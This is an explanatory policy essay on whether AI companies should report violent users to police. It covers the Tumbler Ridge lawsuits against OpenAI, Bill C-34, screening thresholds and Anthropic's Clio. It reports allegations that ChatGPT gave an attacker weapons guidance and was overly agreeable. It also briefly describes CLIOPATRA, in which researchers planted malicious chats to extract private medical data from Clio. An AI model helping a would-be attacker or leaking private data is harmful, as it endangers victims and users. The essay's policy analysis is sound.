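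Tatiana Tarasoff's parents sued, and in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or by professional standards should know, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. The court wrote that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins." California's legislature later narrowed the duty to serious threats of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim.

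An AI company resembles a therapist in that people tell chatbots what they might tell a therapist, and the company may be the only one that knows. But even a therapist might not have been liable on the facts of June 2025. OpenAI says its reviewers found no credible and imminent planning, and no published account of that first set of chats mentions a named victim.

*Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, by the Canadian law professor Diab, gives the main reason to doubt the analogy. Diab explains that threat assessment depends on a patient's history, circumstances and access to weapons as well as on words, and that even professionals who know all this find it hard. AI companies, he writes, have only "fragments of language". The same objection applies to comparisons with banks, which Canadian law requires to report suspicious transactions, because a bank can see the transaction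 itself.

The Tumbler Ridge case only partly supports Diab. The police had context that OpenAI lacked, including the attacker's involuntary hospital stays, but they hadn't seen the chats. That is a good argument for letting the company pass on what it has and leaving the assessment to others. Diab replies that police would then receive many ambiguous fragments and have to find the context for each.

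AI companies also differ from therapists in scale. A therapist may have several dozen patients and a professional obligation to keep their secrets, which makes each breach a deliberate exception. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, so a duty to warn whenever it "should have known" of a threat would in effect require it to judge all of them.

### What the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits claim

One suit, filed in British Columbia in March 2026, concerns Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old who survived three gunshots with a severe brain injury. According to The Next Web, the suit alleges that ChatGPT gave the attacker guidance on weapons and on earlier massacres.

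Seven families sued OpenAI in California soon after Sam Altman apologised in April. According to The Verge's *Tumbler Ridge families are suing OpenAI* (2026), they say the company kept quiet to protect its reputation before a planned share offering. They also call its account of the ban a lie, alleging that the attacker followed OpenAI's instructions for opening a new account. They blame the "defective" design of GPT-4o and accuse the company of aiding and abetting the shooting. OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o for being too agreeable. Another thirty plaintiffs brought the total to 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*.

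In September the province of British Columbia and the local school board filed their own suit. Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, counts eight claims under California law and notes that no court has applied the legal duty central to the suit to an AI company.

OpenAI first argued that the cases belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses, records and police are (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). On 7 December it asked for dismissal on the merits, arguing that it doesn't owe the duty of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens "a readily identifiable person". It also accused the plaintiffs of quoting selectively, and said that ChatGPT refused the attacker's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. No court had ruled on these arguments when OpenAI filed them.

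The suits make two complaints with different consequences for privacy. If OpenAI is liable for failing to warn, every AI company will have a reason to report more users. If it is liable because ChatGPT encouraged or helped the attacker, the remedy is a safer product, which needn't involve the police. Judge Corley called ChatGPT's responses to someone who said she was a minor with mental health problems "a central issue", so the second complaint may matter at least as much as the first.

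Failure-to-warn claims also depend heavily on OpenAI having noticed the account. Unless courts also hold companies responsible for what they should have noticed, companies could reduce their liability by monitoring less.

### Why a duty to search is different

A legislature could remove that incentive by ordering companies to search, but in the United States this might backfire. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, so prosecutors can generally use what a private company finds on its own initiative. But the amendment also applies to a company acting as the government's agent, as it might be under such an order.

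The leading case is *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), about drug and alcohol tests on railway workers. Federal rules required private railways to carry out some of the tests and allowed them to carry out others. The Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment even to the optional tests, because the government had done enough to encourage them.

Suppose Congress ordered AI companies to search every conversation for planned attacks, and a company found a real plot. The company would have searched without a warrant or any prior reason to suspect that user. The defendant could argue that the search was really the government's and was unconstitutional. If a court agreed, prosecutors might be unable to use the conversation or much of what the police found because of it. The court might instead uphold the search, as the Supreme Court upheld drug and alcohol tests of railway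 workers. But the Supreme Court upheld those tests because they served railway safety and weren't meant to produce evidence for prosecutions, so its reasoning applies poorly to a search meant to alert the police.

Congress avoided the problem with child abuse material by requiring companies to report what they find, while stating in the law that they don't have to look for it. Courts have relied on that statement in treating companies' scans as private searches. A law on planned violence could do the same, but a company could then avoid the duty to report by not looking.

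Voluntary arrangements carry some of the same risk. Diab prefers standards that governments negotiate with companies, as Canada's AI minister did with OpenAI in March 2026. If American officials negotiated in detail what a company should search for, a defendant could argue that the government had encouraged the search, as it did in *Skinner*.

### Duties that lawmakers have proposed

No US state appears to have enacted a general duty for AI companies to report violent users to the police. Early laws on companion chatbots in New York and California address suicide and self-harm, and neither requires a call to the police. New York's, in force since November 2025, requires a protocol for detecting signs of suicide or self-harm and directing the user to crisis services. California's, in force since January 2026, has a similar requirement, and from July 2027 companies must also report each year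 how many crisis referral notices they issued.

Canada has come closest to legislating on the subject. Two weeks after the shooting, Owen and Hayes (2026), in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, urged ministers to bring chatbots under a planned online safety law. The law professor Michael Geist (2026) disagreed in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI*, a response to reports that the AI minister might press companies to report more from private chats.

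The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. Under the bill, if a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone or to harm themselves, the chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct them to a crisis service where a human is available. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes this as almost certainly a response to Tumbler Ridge. Companies that break the rules face penalties of up to $10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater.

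The bill doesn't require companies to notify the police that somebody may kill or seriously injure another person, but they must publish the criteria, "if any", by which they decide to do so. Freezenet's *An Analysis of Bill C-34* quotes the version of this rule for social media services, which must also disclose how many notifications they made, to which police forces and in what circumstances. These services may not mention a police report when they notify a user of action against a post. The ban protects investigations, but it also puts into law the lack of notice that critics object to.

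The bill does not cover private messaging. It would apply to the hypothetical novelist's question to a chatbot, but not to the market message if its writer sent it privately to a friend. That is a strange result for a law inspired by an attack, though it is easier to defend if the aim is to govern what chatbots do.

Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a legal advocacy group, argues in an opinion article for the Epoch Times that the duty to interrupt forces companies to monitor everything. He is right that software can't find the conversations it must interrupt without checking the others. But a company can show somebody a crisis line without telling the police anything. Neilson also predicts that unclear rules and heavy penalties will push companies to report more people. This is reasonable, since companies have as much reason as the police to fear blame for an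 ignored threat.

Greater caution could have a large effect even if OpenAI referred few of its users. If ten million Canadians use ChatGPT, OpenAI would refer about ten of them to the police a year at its present rate. If caution led it to refer one in 10,000, the police would receive 1,000 reports a year, and the extra 990 would presumably be weaker cases.

Winnipeg Free Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026) reported in June that British Columbia welcomed Bill C-34 but thought it fell short. In September the province asked for a change to the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI, according to iNFOnews.ca's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026). Days later Prime Minister Mark Carney promised that Parliament would deal with AI safety in the autumn, but Karadeglija's *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says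 after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026) noted that it wasn't clear whether he meant C-34 or another bill. By 5 December the committee studying C-34 had one day of public testimony left and was due to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

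## Which safeguards reduce the harm, and what do they cost in missed plots?

Bill C-34 and the lawsuits may take years to change how AI companies monitor their users, but companies and police forces could adopt most of the known safeguards now. Each spares some harmless people, and most also let some plots go undetected. Researchers have measured few of these effects, so anyone choosing between safeguards will often have to estimate how many plots each would miss.

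### Looking for preparation instead of belief

A policy of checking messages for talk of targets, weapons, timing and avoiding the police, while ignoring opinions, would not flag most angry people, including the writer of the invented rant. The best argument for it is that talk of ideology didn't identify the people who acted in Brown and colleagues' study or on Stormfront.

Rose and Morrison's 31 plotters give an idea of how many people a narrower search would miss. A perfect search of what they wrote online would have found 18 who expressed support for ISIS or for violence, but only 7 who shared details of a plan. A policy covering both plan details and stated intent to attack would have found at least 11. In practice, the narrower searches lose less than these figures suggest, because the broadest one would also have found huge numbers of harmless sympathisers, and no police force could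 have investigated them all.

The policy also misses people who are fixated on violence but have no plan yet, as OpenAI's old test did with the Tumbler Ridge attacker. Witnesses at the public inquiry into the Southport murders have described a similar gap in British services. The inquiry heard a call for guidance so that councils don't have to decide whether someone prone to violence is a potential terrorist (Merrick, 2026, *Southport inquiry hears call for clearer council guidance*). An education official told the inquiry that the present system is "not working" for schools (Lucas, 2026, *'Expanded' prevent system needed, says DfE boss*).

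### Ranking cases for people to judge

Software can also rank cases and leave the decision to a trained assessor. Many threat assessors already use structured professional judgement, in which they work through a fixed list of factors and then decide for themselves instead of adding up points. A language model could find the passages relevant to each factor.

Pelzer thinks a good classifier could reduce what analysts have to read, but he would rather use such tools to help officers who already monitor known extremists. One candidate is the Profile Risk Assessment Tool, which scores 30 features of a person's writing. Its developers had only 11 politically or religiously motivated offenders to learn from, so an officer should treat a high score only as a reason to read further. Pelzer notes that German police may "patrol" the internet without suspecting anyone but may not systematically analyse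 what users post. In group discussions, citizens accepted monitoring of known violent extremists but not mass surveillance. Restricting the tools to known extremists would miss attackers the police don't already know about.

Human reviewers remove errors. Moore and colleagues, for example, rejected nearly two in five of Gemini's flags for violent thoughts. But reviewers can also dismiss a real plan, especially after hundreds of harmless cases in a row. Managers could test for this by slipping old cases with known outcomes into the queue and hiding the model's score until the reviewer has written down an opinion. No AI company appears to have published such a test.

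### Moving the threshold

Suppose a company has 100 million users, 100 of whom are preparing violence, and its software scores every user from 0 to 10. Someone has to choose the minimum score at which a person reads a user's case. All the numbers in this table are illustrative.

| Reviewers read users who score | Real cases reviewed | Harmless people reviewed | Extra harmless people for each further real case |
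| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 or more | 40 | 2,000 | 50 |
| 8 or more | 60 | 10,000 | 400 |
| 7 or more | 75 | 50,000 | 2,700 |
| 6 or more | 85 | 250,000 | 20,000 |
| 5 or more | 90 | 1,000,000 | 150,000 |

As the threshold drops, reviewers must read the chats of more harmless people to find each additional case, because the plainest plans get the highest scores and lower-scoring messages look more like ordinary talk. Lowering the threshold from 8 to 7 finds 15 more real cases, but reviewers also read the chats of 40,000 more harmless people. At ten minutes per person, that is about 440 hours for each additional case, or 11 weeks of one reviewer's time. Lowering it from 7 to 6 takes about 3,300 hours for each additional case, or nearly two years of one reviewer's time.

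With the threshold at 6, reviewers read an average of about 2,900 harmless people's chats for every real case, which a company could perhaps defend. But they had to read 20,000 for each of the last ten cases, and that is the relevant figure for deciding whether to lower the threshold to 6.

A strict threshold of 9 misses 60 of the 100 people preparing violence. Lowering it to 8 seems an easy choice, since the company finds 20 more of them for 8,000 more short readings. Below 8, each further case means flagging 2,700 harmless people, and whether that is acceptable depends on what a flag leads to. It may be acceptable if a reviewer reads for ten minutes and closes the file, but not if the police visit all 2,700. A company can therefore set a low threshold for mild responses and a much higher one for calling the police.

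Any large AI company could fill in the column for harmless people fairly accurately from its own records, but the column for real cases is much harder to fill in because the company would have to find out what users above and below the threshold went on to do.

### Responses short of the police

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) lists several milder responses that OpenAI announced in October 2026. ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking. When recent chats show warning signs of violence, it will be more cautious with information that people could misuse. It will be able to end a chat automatically if someone seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming another person, and OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several such endings. OpenAI hasn't defined the warning signs or published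 how many chats it expects to end.

These measures do far less harm to an innocent user than a police visit would. The novelist might lose some detail about how detectives solved an old bombing, but the police would not come to her door. The rule on past attacks still applies equally to her, to a historian and to a would-be imitator, regardless of their reasons.

Milder responses can also lose evidence. The Florida analyst gave ChatGPT a place, a time and a method, which OpenAI might never have seen if the chat had ended at his first violent remark. But an interruption may also make someone stop. No published study appears to have measured whether ending a chat makes violence more or less likely.

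Parents can do things a company can't, such as check whether there is a gun in the house. Since July 2026, OpenAI has alerted parents with a linked account when it deactivates a teenager's account over violent threats or acts. OpenAI says it consulted Moonshot, an organisation that works to prevent online violence, on the design. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI is also working on alerts for paused accounts. An alert can do harm if the parent is violent, and parents receive none if the teenager registered as an adult or never linked an account with them.

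The best test of such responses covers self-harm and mental health, not violence. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, testers tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched its teen mode. They set up more than a dozen new accounts, each linked to a parent's account, and wrote openly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, but no parent received an alert. Parents received alerts only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. ChatGPT also failed to direct users to crisis help in more than one in four of the cases that called for it.

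If alerts about violence work the same way, they would miss a teenager who reveals a plan in a first conversation. The institute gets some of its funding from companies whose products it evaluates, but its findings here are not flattering to them.

Milder responses also need someone to take on the case. The Children's Commissioner for England's *Violence-fixated children referred to Prevent, and then sent back again* (2026) reports that at least 65% of the Prevent referrals involving children from schools and colleges went back to education settings. Schools that had asked for help often ended up responsible for the same child.

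### Evidence from outside the text

Under this safeguard, a message can start an inquiry, but the police must find other evidence before they search a home or arrest anyone. That evidence could be a weapon, a visit to the target or an earlier threat that a witness remembers. If officers in Tennessee had talked to the 13-year-old's friends before arresting her, they would have learned that the friends had been teasing her.

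The rule would also have stopped most or all of the 104 prosecutions that Ramati attributes to the Israeli program, since none of the indictments mentioned evidence of that kind. The Israeli Security Agency would presumably call this a weakness of the rule, because the agency aimed to reach people before they had done anything that left evidence.

The delay from an inquiry lasting a few days would probably still leave time to stop most plots, since Schuurman and colleagues found that lone attackers usually began talking months or years beforehand. When a message names a place and a time a few hours away, police can guard the place or talk to the writer without arresting him.

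The rule is dangerous if it requires one kind of evidence. The Florida analyst owned no guns, according to his lawyer, so officers waiting for proof of a weapon might have left him alone. But he had told ChatGPT that he sent his former girlfriend photographs of guns, and she could have confirmed that by phone.

### Clio and the limits of patterns

A company can learn a lot about its users without looking at any one of them. Anthropic built Clio to do this, and *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works.

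1. A language model notes a few attributes of each conversation, such as its topic, and leaves out private details.
2. Software converts the topics into numbers that reflect their meaning and groups similar conversations together.
3. Clio discards any group with too few accounts or conversations.
4. A language model writes a title and a short summary for each remaining group, again without private details.
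5. Another check removes any group whose summary still contains private information.

Analysts using Clio see only the groups of conversations that remain after filtering. Clio sorted 19,476 invented chats by topic with 94% accuracy. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, researchers found no private data in the final summaries. A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81.

Clio can't identify a lone attacker, because these steps remove anything that only one account does. If somebody discussed the attack on the Mill Street market with Claude, Clio might put the conversation in a large group about organising events, and the summary would describe what most of that group had in common. Or it might form a tiny group about attacking markets and then discard it. Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio is no use for finding "a single example of extreme misuse".

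Anthropic also runs a version of Clio for safety work, without the minimum group sizes and the final check. *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* acknowledges that staff can link this version's results to individual accounts, though only a small number of staff may see them. The safety version uncovered a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke the rules. It can detect abuse that many accounts repeat, but one person planning one attack doesn't create such a pattern. Clio also loses much of its privacy advantage over ordinary monitoring once staff can trace results to accounts.

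Clio could do more to reduce false flags. Tamkin and colleagues compared how often Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged each group of conversations with another Claude model's rating of how worrying the group was. The classifiers had often flagged harmless requests for help with CVs, questions about computer security and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. They also missed conversations, flagging only 31% of a group that involved unrestricted roleplay on sensitive themes. These were 2024 classifiers, but a company could use the same method today to learn whether its violence detector mostly flags novelists, without anyone reading their drafts. Clio also records each conversation's language, so a company could compare errors between languages. However, one model is checking another, and they may make the same mistakes.

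Clio's privacy protection can also fail. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) planted malicious chats in a local copy of the system and extracted the medical history from up to 65% of the artificial chats they targeted. Anthropic acknowledged the risk and said it was exploring further protections. Anthropic (2026) has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and let three outside research groups use it for their own studies. The company found that a badly worded question can lead the tool to sort conversations misleadingly, and that such errors are hard to catch because no one can read the conversations behind the results.

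### Published numbers and outside audits

Publishing how often flags are wrong would probably lead to the fewest missed plots of any safeguard. Unlike publishing the exact rules, it would give plotters almost no help in avoiding a flag. A company could publish the number of cases at each step, from the first flag to what the police found.

OpenAI's Community Safety Report may include some of this. Rijo reports that OpenAI has promised a first edition in early 2027, which will explain how the company trains its systems to detect, investigate and respond to violence and other safety problems. It will also give anonymised examples of violence-related harm, describe new safeguards and policy changes, and include "relevant data to support these findings". OpenAI has not promised figures for precision, for errors by language or ethnicity, or for what happened to the people it reported. Under the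 wording of the promise, OpenAI decides which findings are "meaningful".

At the third-quarter rate, the report would cover about 400 referrals, few enough for OpenAI to ask the police about every one but too few to compare many languages or countries. For those comparisons, OpenAI would need people to check a sample of flags from each language or country, since flags are presumably far more numerous than referrals.

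An outside auditor could check the company's numbers. The Youth AI Safety Institute showed that outsiders can discover alerts that never arrive, but outsiders can't see which users the software flagged. An auditor with inside access could read a random sample of upheld flags, dismissed flags and cases just below the threshold. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, announced in November 2026, is a useful model. It brings in Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to evaluate OpenAI's model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems, with rules on conflicts of interest and publication. The main drawback of auditing flags this way is that more strangers would read private chats.

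### Notice, appeal and deletion

OpenAI's published process doesn't include telling users that they have been referred to the police, so they can't correct a mistake before the police act on it. Telling them immediately could be dangerous, because a real plotter might destroy evidence or attack sooner. Delaying the notice would avoid most of that danger. Under American wiretap law, a judge must normally ensure that the people named in a wiretap order are notified within 90 days after it ends, but can postpone the notice for good reason. AI companies could follow the same timetable unless the police asked for longer.

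In its April 2026 account of its safeguards, OpenAI says reviewers have limited access to users' information and work in secure systems. The account gives no deadline for deleting the files of people whom reviewers clear, and no limit on other uses of those files. In the illustrative table, a threshold of 7 puts 50,000 harmless people a year under review. If the flags arrived evenly and fell on different people each year, a company that kept every file for five years would eventually hold files on 250,000 harmless people, and deleting the files after 90 days would reduce that to about 12,000.

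Deleting flags can lose a lead, because people whom investigators set aside do sometimes attack. MI5 had looked at both Khalid Masood, who killed five people at Westminster in 2017, and Salman Abedi, who murdered 22 in Manchester two months later, but was no longer investigating either man. It still had its records, and they didn't prevent either attack. A sensible compromise would be to delete dismissed flags within months and keep upheld ones for longer, though the company would lose some false alarms that it could have used to improve its classifier.

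A company can also promise to use flagged chats only to prevent violence, and not for advertising or reporting minor offences. Such a rule would lose evidence of other crimes but miss hardly any attack plans. It can't bind a court, however, as the order for 20 million ChatGPT conversations in the copyright case shows. Deleting chats protects users better, because the company then has no chats to hand over.
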